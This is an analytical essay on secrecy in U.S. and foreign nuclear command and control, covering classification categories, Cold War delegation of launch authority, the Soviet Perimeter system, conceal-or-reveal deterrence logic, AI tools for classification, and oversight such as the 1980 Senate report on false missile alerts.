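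An older set of rules, the U.S. Air Force's *Safeguarding the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP)* (1994), shows more clearly how such a category works. Only designated commanders and senior staff could grant access, and they did so by numbered category, so a person approved for one part of the plan could not automatically read another. Staff stored the papers apart from other secrets and marked each sensitive paragraph "(TS)(SIOP-ESI)". The double marking shows that the category was an extra restriction on Top Secret information, so removing that restriction alone would not have made a paragraph public. Every January, major commands reported how many military, civilian and contract staff had access.

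| Category | Typical contents | Who may see it | Who can declassify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Weapon designs, locks and their weaknesses | Cleared people with a need to know, under Atomic Energy Act rules | Department of Energy, jointly with Defense for military use |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Deployments, yields | Cleared people with a need to know; allies only by special agreement | Energy and Defense jointly |
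| National security information | Warning, communications, most plans and procedures | People with a clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | The classifying agency, the appeals panel or the President; often automatic after 25 years |
| Special access program | Unusually sensitive projects | People approved for that program | As for the underlying information |
| NC2-ESI | Parts of nuclear war plans and command procedures | People whom a designated official has approved | As for the underlying information |

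One launch could involve nearly all of these categories. The design of a warhead's lock is Restricted Data, and the warhead's location may be Formerly Restricted Data. The plan the President chooses is national security information and probably carries the NC2-ESI marking. A new radio that transmits the order might belong to a special access program.

Most command information comes under the executive order, so a president could probably publish the rules for using AI in missile warning without new legislation. Publishing how software might defeat a weapon's lock would involve the Atomic Energy Act.

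### What outsiders can read

The boundary between public and secret often runs through a single subject.

| Subject | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The President alone can order nuclear use | Current arrangements if the President and successors cannot be reached |
| War plans | General doctrine and the titles of some planning documents | Targets, timing and the options in the President's satchel |
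| Authentication | The existence of codes and the two-person rule | The codes, the full procedures and the coding equipment's details |
| Warning and communications | Program names, budgets and testimony | Gaps in coverage and the conditions under which systems fail |
| Weapon safety | The four official safety and control standards | Specific vulnerabilities and many test results |

Public budgets and testimony contain a good deal of information about nuclear command. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that the Pentagon wanted $4.7 billion for space-based missile warning in fiscal year 2025, and that the head of Strategic Command had called the AEHF communications satellites "fully deployed". An analyst can learn from such sources what the government is buying and roughly when it will arrive, but not how well it would work under attack.

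Official sources sometimes disclose that a document exists but withhold its text. A 2017 index of Joint Chiefs of Staff directives lists a nuclear supplement to a strategic plan, with the dates of its revisions, but marks the text Top Secret and "Not Releasable". The Pentagon's public website gives the title of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) System* (2015) and directs authorized users to a classified network for the text. A public U.S. Air Force instruction lists the five functions of nuclear command and cites a secret directive as the authority for them.

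The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, can make some of this information public. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) reports that Strategic Command released a June 2020 instruction on missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. Former officers supply much of the other public information. Blair's minute-by-minute timeline is his own reconstruction, and the government has not published an official one.

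### How the secrecy grew

Nuclear secrecy began before there was a government program to protect, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others urged colleagues in 1939 and 1940 not to publish fission research that might help Germany. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, then made secrecy the default. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, all the project's atomic information was "born classified", and officials gave little thought to principles for releasing any of it until the war was nearly over.

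In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a long technical account of the Manhattan Project. The public learned a great deal about the physics from it, and scientists learned which subjects they could now discuss. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the wartime default of secrecy permanent law by creating a category of information called Restricted Data.

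*Nuclear Secrecy* (Alvira, 2023) summarizes the historian Alex Wellerstein's account of how this system expanded and contracted. Activists got information released, he finds, but the government reversed its early openness in the face of new threats. Two such threats were the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 and the exposure of the spy Klaus Fuchs a few months later. Some openness returned in 1954, when a revised Act let private companies build reactors and created the procedure for Formerly Restricted Data. The Energy Department declassified large amounts of information in the 1990s, then became more cautious after allegations of Chinese espionage at the weapons laboratories.

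Secrecy about command grew separately, along with the war plans. The first SIOP, completed in 1960, combined the Air Force's and Navy's targets in one plan, so an enemy who obtained that single document could learn most of what the United States would do in a nuclear war. The Department of Defense's *Application of Special Eligibility and Clearance Requirements in the SIOP-ESI Program* (1978) contains special eligibility rules for contractors who needed to see the plan's most sensitive parts. The United States later dropped the name SIOP but kept tight control over access.

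### The orders that presidents signed in advance

For decades, the US government concealed that presidents had given military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower approved the policy in 1957, and by the end of 1959 detailed instructions were ready for senior commanders. If an attack left no time to reach the President, the commanders could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States and, in some circumstances, American forces abroad. They could also retaliate for a nuclear attack on the country if neither the President nor a successor could be found.

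The arrangement was meant to prevent a surprise attack on Washington from paralyzing the response, the same danger that Perimeter was designed to address. It also increased the risk of unauthorized or mistaken use. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if communications failed. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson both left the arrangement in place.

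Johnson told voters something different during the 1964 election campaign. His opponent, Barry Goldwater, wanted to give NATO's commander more authority over battlefield nuclear weapons. Johnson said in a speech in Seattle that nuclear weapons would be released by presidential decision alone. That was true only in the sense that a president had made the decision years earlier, without knowing what the attack would look like.

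Former officials and historians had described the delegation over the years, but documentary proof came only in 1998, 41 years after the policy was approved. That year the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published newly declassified records. Eisenhower's instructions themselves were released in 2001.

Another release, in 2012, covered the orders to be followed if the President died or disappeared during an attack. Until Johnson changed them in October 1968, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's revision allowed a more limited response and no longer called for nuclear retaliation against a conventional attack.

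These documents changed historians' understanding of the Cold War more than they changed current policy. Historians of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis now had to consider not only what Kennedy would order but also what commanders could do if they lost contact with him. The papers also showed that "presidential authority" could include an order signed long before a war. Today's arrangements remain secret.

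The 1968 revision also shows that secrecy limits who can find mistakes. Insiders found the flaw in those orders, but allies, most members of Congress and outside experts could not have pointed it out. Instructions telling software how to respond if the President cannot be reached would probably receive similar protection. If a system installed in 2027 stayed secret for as long as Eisenhower's policy did, the public would see the first documents on it in about 2068.

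### Britain, France, Russia and China

Other nuclear-armed states draw the boundary in different places.

Britain acknowledges the prime minister's sealed letters to submarine commanders but keeps their contents secret. Officials destroy the letters unread when a prime minister leaves office. In 2021 the government stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile. Britain also holds American nuclear secrets under a 1958 agreement. US law permits exchanges of Restricted Data on nuclear weapons only with a country that has made substantial progress in developing them.

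French law permanently closes archives that could help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear weapons. In principle, this rule is stricter than the American rules for war plans, because it covers use as well as design and has no end date.

Russia has published the general conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, most recently in November 2024, but little about how it would transmit an order to use them. China publishes its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but not the size of its arsenal. Outsiders piece together its command system from Chinese military writings, satellite images and US government reports. Russia and China may never release their equivalents of Eisenhower's instructions, so American practice can look more dangerous than theirs because it is better documented.

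### What AI adds to the secrets

AI creates new kinds of records to protect. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official responsible for arms control, called each country's integration of AI into its military "a well-kept secret". The secret may be in the training data, the model, the test results or the records of failures.

Training data for a missile-warning classifier could include infrared recordings that show what American satellites can detect. A model may memorize parts of its training data, so it could reveal what is in the recordings even if they are kept secret. Federal regulations on nuclear information define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If a user could get a language model to reproduce Restricted Data, the model's file would presumably meet that definition.

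Such a model would be harder to declassify than a report, because a reviewer can read a whole report and black out the sensitive lines but can't read everything a model might write. If developers mixed Restricted Data with ordinary military documents in one training set, they might have to protect the whole model under the stricter rules indefinitely. Training separate models would avoid this, but each would contain less information.

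Test results raise a different problem. Suppose a classifier finds 95 percent of mobile launchers in open country but only 40 percent of those under a certain type of netting. An American officer needs both figures to know when to distrust the software, but an opponent who learned them would hide its launchers under that netting. Reporting only an average of 80 percent would reveal less to the opponent, but the officer would also learn much less from it.

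Failure records are sensitive for the same reason. The regulations forbid officials to classify nuclear information to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment, and the executive order contains a similar ban. But a report on why a warning program mistook a cloud for a missile may both embarrass the agency and reveal a weakness. An official can then give a lawful reason for keeping the report secret, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. Secrecy also makes it harder for Congress and auditors to learn from failures.

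Commercial AI models add another set of secrets. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon was deploying frontier models adapted for military use. A model's supplier may treat its training data and methods as trade secrets, while the armed forces classify how they use the model. Each may therefore lack part of the record needed to explain an error.

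### Using AI to decide what is secret

The Pentagon also wants AI to help manage secrets. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale deployment of automated classification within six months. The system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), is a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that if the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout had begun.

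An original classification decision is the first ruling that a piece of information is secret. Designated officials have historically made these rulings, and other staff apply them to documents. The Air Force said in an August notice that hundreds of officials did this work with old tools, which led to high error rates and frequent overclassification. It also reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, reading them once would take about 2,300 people a full year.

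Software could get through such a backlog, but small error rates would matter. If 1 percent of the pages contain information that is still sensitive, and the software recognizes 99 percent of those, it would miss about 14,000 pages. Human reviewers have made this mistake too. In the 1990s, agencies declassified records that still contained nuclear weapon data. Congress then required the Energy Department to report such releases, and the law has called for quarterly reports since 2000, according to the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*.

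Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce misclassification and help allies get information sooner. He also warned that software could make mistakes faster, and that an opponent could combine harmless releases into something sensitive. For example, if one document gave the date when a warning radar closes for repairs and another showed which directions the remaining radars cover, the two together would reveal a gap. Software that checks one page at a time would miss it, but software that can search the whole archive might find such combinations better than a person could.

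If ACME's developers train it on records that officials classified too highly, it may also reproduce the officials' excessive caution and make it look objective. A better test would compare its decisions with those of independent reviewers who judged the same pages without seeing the old markings. The finished system would need strong protection, since a spy could use a complete guide to what the Pentagon considers secret, and why, to work out where to look.

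The pilot cannot lawfully take over every decision about nuclear secrecy. Only Energy Department officials can rule on whether new information is Restricted Data, and the Energy and Defense Departments must agree before Formerly Restricted Data becomes public. ACME could flag pages for those officials to review. These statutory limits don't apply to most information about nuclear command, because the Pentagon classifies it under the executive order that ACME is designed to help apply.

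## When does secrecy help deterrence, and when does it defeat it?

A government that relies on nuclear deterrence has to make sure its opponent knows that an attack would bring retaliation, while keeping secret how the opponent could prevent that retaliation. These needs conflict when the evidence that would convince the opponent would also reveal what to attack.

A state can show its nuclear weapons to deter an opponent without making them much easier to stop, and a single missile that gets through can destroy a capital. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that even the secretive Soviet Union drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. Revealing details of the command system is riskier, because an enemy who knows which radio link carries the launch order, or which software flaw would block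 it, may be able to stop every missile at once.

### What secrecy protects

Secrecy helps deterrence when it hides weaknesses that an attacker could plan around. In 1979, a task group at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, reported that the warning and communications systems were "fragile". Jamming, sabotage or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could disable them. In 1981, a wider Pentagon report concluded that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive an attack and stay connected to their forces. If the Pentagon had published the first report, Soviet planners would have had a list of weaknesses that still existed in 1981.

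Secrecy also keeps an attacker uncertain. Suppose an attacker knows of four routes by which a launch order can travel and has a 95 percent chance of cutting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of cutting all four is about 81 percent. If it also thinks there is a 30 percent chance of an undiscovered fifth route, its estimated chance of success falls to about 57 percent. The defender benefits even if the fifth route doesn't exist, as long as the attacker can't rule it out.

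The case for secrecy is strongest for equipment and procedures that take years to replace. A military can change a password in an afternoon, but replacing the radios on a whole submarine fleet takes much longer. Some offensive capabilities are also slow to replace. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States hid its success at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s because it feared that Moscow would make them quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the US Navy needed years to recover part of its lost tracking ability.

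Korda, who advocates openness, agrees in *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda* that details of how to build nuclear weapons or gain access to them should stay classified.

### Perimeter, a threat that nobody announced

Secrecy defeats deterrence when it hides the threat itself. In 1985, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if Soviet leaders were killed, but did not tell the United States. The American public learned of it in October 1993, nearly two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an article in *The New York Times* (Blair, 1993).

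One of Blair's sources was Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist who had helped complete the system. Yarynich later told the journalist David Hoffman that keeping the system secret was utter stupidity, because it could deter only an adversary who knew about it. Hoffman recounts this in an obituary essay for West Hawaii Today (2012).

In 1980, President Carter signed a secret directive that made the Soviet leadership a target. Hoffman told Daily Kos that American officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. Moscow, however, hid the system that was supposed to make killing its leaders pointless, so an American planner who thought in 1985 that such a strike might prevent retaliation would have been using badly outdated information.

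There is no evidence that this mistake nearly caused a war. Even without Perimeter, Soviet submarines and missiles gave Washington ample reason for restraint. The secrecy could have mattered a great deal, but only in a crisis so severe that American leaders seriously considered a first strike.

Several explanations for the silence are possible, and none has documentary proof.

One explanation is that Perimeter was mainly meant to reassure the Kremlin. Soviet leaders feared that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. According to Hoffman, a leader who received a warning could switch Perimeter on and leave the decision to officers in a bunker, instead of making it within those minutes. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, attributes a similar view to Yarynich, who reportedly saw the system as a buffer against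 hasty decisions based on unverified information. The wiki is a weak source, but the idea fits Hoffman's account. Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders while remaining secret. However, this explains why it was worth building, not why Moscow hid it, since announcing it could have deterred Washington as well without making Soviet leaders feel less safe.

Hoffman guesses, though he says he has no proof, that Soviet leaders feared the United States would target the system if it found out. Blair's description makes this plausible, because the launch order depended on a radio station near Moscow and a buried antenna, which had to reach rockets as far as 600 miles away. The United States was also reportedly working on ways to block such orders. Documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained describe a program called CANOPY WING, which aimed to jam Soviet communications just before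 an attack and use computer-simulated voices to send false commands to submarines. If Moscow saw those documents, it had good reason to hide its backup system.

Soviet officials displayed their missiles but hid the command system. This supports Hoffman's guess, because the choice makes more sense if they were hiding what an enemy could disable. Habit may also have played a part, since they kept most military matters secret, but it doesn't explain why they displayed the missiles.

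Moscow could have announced that the system existed without saying where it was. American officials might have dismissed the claim as a bluff, and even after the secret came out, experts disagreed about how much of the system was automatic.

American commanders held advance authority to order a nuclear launch. Blair called this the American version of the doomsday machine, with less technology and more people able to give the order. Washington kept it secret too, so each government had prepared for the death of its leaders in a way that the other could only suspect.

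### Conceal or reveal?

Governments face the same choice with many other military secrets. A new tank still works after the enemy reads about it, but a method of jamming missiles may stop working once the enemy understands it. Green and Long call the second type a clandestine capability. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, summarized the Pentagon's approach in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

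Green and Long suggest that officials ask whether they could replace the capability if they lost it, and how easily the opponent could counter it. CANOPY WING was hard to replace, and Moscow could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited, so concealment was the obvious choice. Both conditions were reversed in 1983, when the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defense radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about a Soviet fighter shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and new radio procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet air-defense forces, which would probably have resisted them.

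A government can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let Moscow learn that American stealth aircraft could evade radar but apparently fed Soviet spies false technical details. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

Green and Long later found in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when someone could duplicate it anyway and when the opponent may struggle to respond. Most earlier scholars had seen little incentive to reveal such capabilities. The article qualifies that view for long peacetime rivalries, in which a hidden advantage may never be used in battle and cannot deter opponents while it stays hidden.

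Concealment can also confuse the government that practices it. Green and Long report that even in classified wargames, many players lack clearance for the most secret programs. Organizers tell them only that a capability exists and will work, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". A commander who has trained this way may not know when the real system would fail.

### Two countries with different beliefs

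Cyberattacks are an extreme case of the conceal-or-reveal problem. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to prepare, but engineers issued fixes within weeks of its discovery. An intruder who gives enough detail to prove it has broken into a network also tells the victim what to fix, but without any detail its claim sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. It can leave two countries in a crisis with different beliefs about who would win.

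*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* represents such a crisis as a game of chicken. Each country stands firm or gives way, and the worst outcome for both is that neither gives way. Suppose the outcomes have these illustrative values for each of two countries, A and B:

- Winning, because only the other side gives way: 100
- Compromise, because both give way: 0
- Giving way while the other side stands firm: −100
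- Nuclear war, because both stand firm: −1,000

A country should stand firm only if it thinks the chance that the other side will give way is greater than

(giving way − war) ÷ [(winning − compromise) + (giving way − war)] = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

This high threshold makes both sides careful.

Now suppose A secretly breaks into B's command network and is 95 percent confident that B could not fire its weapons. A war without nuclear retaliation would be worth 0 to A, because its losses from fighting would cancel out its gains. The expected value of war to A is therefore 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 0 = −50. That is better than the −100 it would get by giving way, so A stands firm whatever it expects B to do.

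B doesn't know about the intrusion and, based on past crises, thinks A will give way 95 percent of the time. This is above the 90 percent threshold, so B stands firm too, and they go to war. If B had known about the intrusion, it would have given way and lost 100 instead of 1,000, and A would have gained 100 instead of expecting to lose 50. But if A proves its claim by describing the intrusion, B can repair the network, and A again risks losing 1,000.

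A little suspicion would change B's decision. If B saw a 10 percent chance that A had broken in and would certainly stand firm, it would put the chance of A giving way at only 85.5 percent (0.9 × 0.95), and B would give way itself. In this example, B stands firm only if it puts the chance of an intrusion below about 5 percent. Gartzke and Lindsay also accept that a country worried about its deterrent may behave more cautiously, but they expect countries to underestimate the danger. In Schneider and colleagues' cyber-weapon wargame, many players who knew only of their own vulnerability also said it had made them more cautious.

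A could also exploit B's suspicion by bluffing. Gartzke and Lindsay set out how the danger depends on what B finds:

| What B finds | If A has not broken in | If A has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War is more likely, because only A knows that B is weaker |
| An apparent intrusion that it cannot repair in time | B may yield to a bluff or strike before it loses its weapons | B may yield to a real threat or strike before it loses its weapons |
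| An apparent intrusion that it believes it has repaired | B becomes more hostile because of a false alarm | B's forces recover, but B now knows A's intentions |

They see the greatest risk in a crisis between a strong country and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong country is more likely to break into the other's nuclear command system, and the weak one is less likely to notice an intrusion. An ally that relies on B's nuclear protection might also provoke A without knowing that the protection has failed.

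In the example, A is very confident in its cyberattack. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to a nuclear command network and control it covertly. If A were only 85 percent confident, its expected value for war would be −150, and it would no longer stand firm regardless of what B did. But to stand firm, it would still need only a one-in-three chance that B would give way, instead of nine in ten. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* notes that scholars disagree about whether uncertainty over such attacks encourages states to strike first or hold back.

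### AI that a rival can't inspect

Military capabilities that depend on AI are harder to reveal convincingly. A rival can count the missiles in a parade or watch a test flight by satellite, but it can't see how often a classifier recognizes a camouflaged launcher. A classifier that finds 95 percent of launchers may use the same satellites and computers as one that finds 40 percent.

Suppose A wants to show that its software can find B's submarines. It could privately tell B where one of them was at 3 a.m. last Tuesday, and B could check this against its own records. But A might have learned the position from a spy. One correct position also doesn't show that A could find every submarine at once, which is what a disarming strike would require. B would also look for whatever had given the submarine away. If it found and fixed a noisy pump, for example, A would lose part of its advantage without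 having shown that it could find the whole fleet.

Green and Long's questions therefore give a government reason to conceal software that searches for weapons, at least when an opponent could defeat it with a new kind of netting or a change of route. The government loses much less by revealing that it uses AI to predict equipment failures, because an opponent can do little with that knowledge.

States are also tempted to exaggerate capabilities that rivals can't easily check. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study of long-term military competition, Mahnken describes how a state can reveal just enough about a capability to make rivals spend money countering something they only partly understand. A vague announcement about AI that finds submarines might have that effect even if the software worked badly.

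The Soviet reaction to President Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield shows how a rival might respond. The shield did not exist, but Soviet officials discussed overwhelming it by putting 38 warheads instead of 10 on each of their 308 largest missiles, Hoffman told Daily Kos. This would have raised the number of warheads on those missiles from 3,080 to 11,704. Mikhail Gorbachev considered the idea but did not carry it out. Rather than add warheads, a rival alarmed by exaggerated claims about AI might adopt launch on warning, so the deception that worked for stealth aircraft could be much more dangerous with AI.

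### A parallel from cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies urged a faster move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when.

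Anthropic had been more open in July. Its post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

The July results also show that some AI achievements are easier to demonstrate than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed and is harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof may need experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. Software for finding submarines has no comparable test that a rival could run without learning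 how to defeat the software.

Disclosing a danger without its details can cause alarm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had unsettled markets before the companies spoke. Any government that uses the affected cryptography, perhaps on military networks, now knows it has a problem but not how serious it is. The announcement may also encourage other laboratories to search for the same weaknesses. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the spread of technology in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, a published exchange about Green and Long's work.

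The parallel with deterrence is limited because the companies wanted people to repair the vulnerable systems, while a state that has broken into an enemy's command network wants the weakness to remain. The companies also had a remedy to recommend and were not threatening anyone. They argued that other laboratories are advancing too and that early discovery gives defenders time to act. A military with a secret weapon would accept that argument only if it expected its rivals to find the same weakness soon.

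### Does secrecy make rivals assume the worst?

Korda argues that nuclear-armed states now withhold too much information about their arsenals. If rivals don't know how many weapons a country has, where it keeps them or when it might use them, they may assume the worst. They then build more weapons of their own and are more likely to misjudge an ambiguous move in a crisis. Alvira similarly argues that responsible disclosure can correct adversaries' exaggerated ideas.

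Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official whom Korda quotes, adds that openness can strengthen deterrence. In his view, the U.S. force would survive an attack, so publishing the number of its weapons would not help anyone defeat it and would show confidence to allies.

The Cold War offers some support for the worry about worst-case thinking. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated Moscow's fear of an American first strike, according to a summary on History News Network. Secrecy was probably not the only cause, because the Soviets made a similar error about the United States in VRYAN, their program for detecting war preparations, even though the United States published far more about its forces.

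Secrecy can also help a weaker country. Wolfsthal's argument works for the United States because its submarines are hard to find, but a country with ten launchers that was equally open might reveal how few targets an attacker has to destroy. Gartzke and Lindsay note that ambiguity lets a weak state gain some deterrence by passing for a stronger one. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, and its rival knows only that the number is between 80 and 200. If the rival is considering a first strike, it has to allow for 200 and may decide not to attack. But it also has to allow for 200 when planning its own defense, so it may build more weapons and contribute to an arms race.

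The effect of secrecy depends on what the government hides. Hiding the location of mobile launchers mainly makes a first strike harder. But if a government hides whether software could launch them, it mainly makes other countries afraid of an accident, and it protects little that an attacker could use. A government could therefore disclose which nuclear tasks it gives to AI and which it forbids, while keeping the software's test results and weaknesses secret. Rivals might still suspect a lie, but the disclosure would do little harm.

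Governments could also discuss these fears privately. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, thinks nuclear-armed states could benefit greatly from discussing the threats they perceive to their command systems. Such talks might discourage cyberattacks on the most sensitive networks. Yarynich hoped the United States and Russia would go further and share the secrets of nuclear command, which he believed would let them deter each other with far fewer warheads. Hoffman writes that neither government was interested, and they argued for a decade over a joint center for early-warning data without setting it up.

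## Who can check how AI is used in nuclear command?

Secrecy keeps opponents from learning the weaknesses of nuclear command, but it also keeps most Americans from checking whether AI adds to those weaknesses. Members of Congress, auditors, inspectors, testers and judges can each examine part of the system, but none of them has full access together with the power to force changes and the freedom to publish.

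| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified reports and briefings | Testimony, reports and, by withholding money, changes to programs | Open hearings and unclassified reports |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Program records, costs and schedules | Nothing directly; it recommends changes | Reports on cost and management |
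| Pentagon inspector general | Classified systems and procedures | Nothing directly; it recommends changes | Sometimes only a report's title |
| Military testers | Equipment and software before use | Fixes, if the department makes passing a condition of use | Very little |
| Courts | What the two sides file in a case | Orders that settle the case | Opinions |
| Cleared advisers | What officials show them | Nothing | What officials approve |
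| Outside researchers | Public documents and released records | Release of records that no exemption protects | Anything they find |
| AI suppliers | The model before delivery | What the contract allows, if they can detect a breach | General test results, but not classified uses |

### Access without publication, and publication without access

Congress has the strongest powers because it pays for the system. The Congressional Budget Office expected nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress held back some Air Force money for fiscal year 2026 until the service reported how it planned to buy a new airborne command post. The Pentagon must also assess every year whether NC3 would keep working under cyberattack. A separate law ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of anything, including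 cyberattacks, that could lead to unauthorized or mistaken nuclear use. These reviews could cover AI as a possible source of failure, but Congress did not design them for that purpose.

Open hearings provide much less information. In April 2026, Air Force general Gebara (2026) told a House subcommittee that the service was replacing everything from delivery platforms to command and control, which would be true whether or not the new systems used AI.

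GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, can publish details when the subject is money or maintenance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*, an article on one such audit, names the six Air Force NC3 systems GAO examined. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General can evaluate wartime operations but may have to keep the results secret. Its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) covers control after a nuclear attack. The office has released no redacted version, so the public can read little more than the title and the date.

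Military testers work closest to the equipment. According to Hayes, the Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained treats NC3 as something testers can measure and sets a figure for how reliably crews carry out command procedures. Testers could similarly measure how often crews follow wrong software recommendations. The results would probably stay classified because they would show an opponent which errors crews tend to miss.

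Outsiders can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but they may wait years. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning* describes a request to several agencies about the false alarm of June 3, 1980. Most of the agencies replied that they had no documents. The National Archives released 24 pages after nearly two years and another 14 about a year later.

Researchers can also piece together public sources. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw used government documents, contract records and commanders' statements for *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (The New Republic, June 2026). He concluded that the kind of AI used in Iran was coming to "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an opponent's missiles before they take off. Contracts and speeches can show what the Pentagon is buying, but not how often the software is wrong or whether crews trust it.

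### The Senate inquiry of 1980

After the two false alarms of June 1980, senators investigated the warning system and published part of what they found. On June 20 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to find out what had happened. Hart visited NORAD and the Pentagon's command center, and committee staff went to the headquarters of Strategic Air Command. In less than four months, the two senators completed *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), with a classified version for the committee and an unclassified one for the public.

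Officers dealt with warnings in three stages, each involving more senior people than the last. The public version gives the senators' count of the conferences held at each stage, figures that an agency might have preferred to keep to itself.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
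| Threat assessment, with senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the President | 0 | 0 |

Anyone could see from these numbers that possible threats were coming up at nearly twice the previous year's rate and that none had reached the final stage.

Hart and Goldwater also explained how a design choice had let a faulty chip cause a false alarm. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip put twos in place of some zeros, the message looked like a warning of incoming missiles. NORAD's own staff could not see what the other posts were receiving. Engineers then changed the format of the test message and gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's data against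 data from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

The senators also criticized how the warning equipment was managed. Several Air Force commands shared responsibility for it, and the Pentagon bought its computers under the same rules as payroll computers. The computer system in use was conceived in 1968 but did not enter service until 1979. Hart and Goldwater wanted one commander to manage the equipment. They also wanted the people who judged whether an attack was under way to stay separate from those who would respond to it.

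They concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, but they asked whether the officers could have recognized a real attack that followed a burst of false data. The officers had recognized the false data quickly, though with some confusion afterwards, but this did not show whether they could have done so.

Because the report was published, other people could use its evidence to reach different conclusions. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*, from 1981, cites the report to argue that a false alarm could lead to war. It points out that a Pacific Command aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Much later, a commentator for Warrior Maven, a defense website, used the same report to argue that claims of a near miss were greatly exaggerated.

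GAO auditors also followed up. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the changes should prevent a repeat of the June alarms, but that NORAD still had to use standard military computers that did not meet its needs. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) told Congress that the system still contained incompatible computers and that the central command center had yet to receive an uninterruptible power supply.

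### What the public version left out

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes three false warnings. The first, on May 28, lasted six seconds. Staff recognized it as an anomaly and took no action. Brown traced it to the same component that failed on June 3 and 6. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the public did not know about the May 28 incident until the memo came out decades later.

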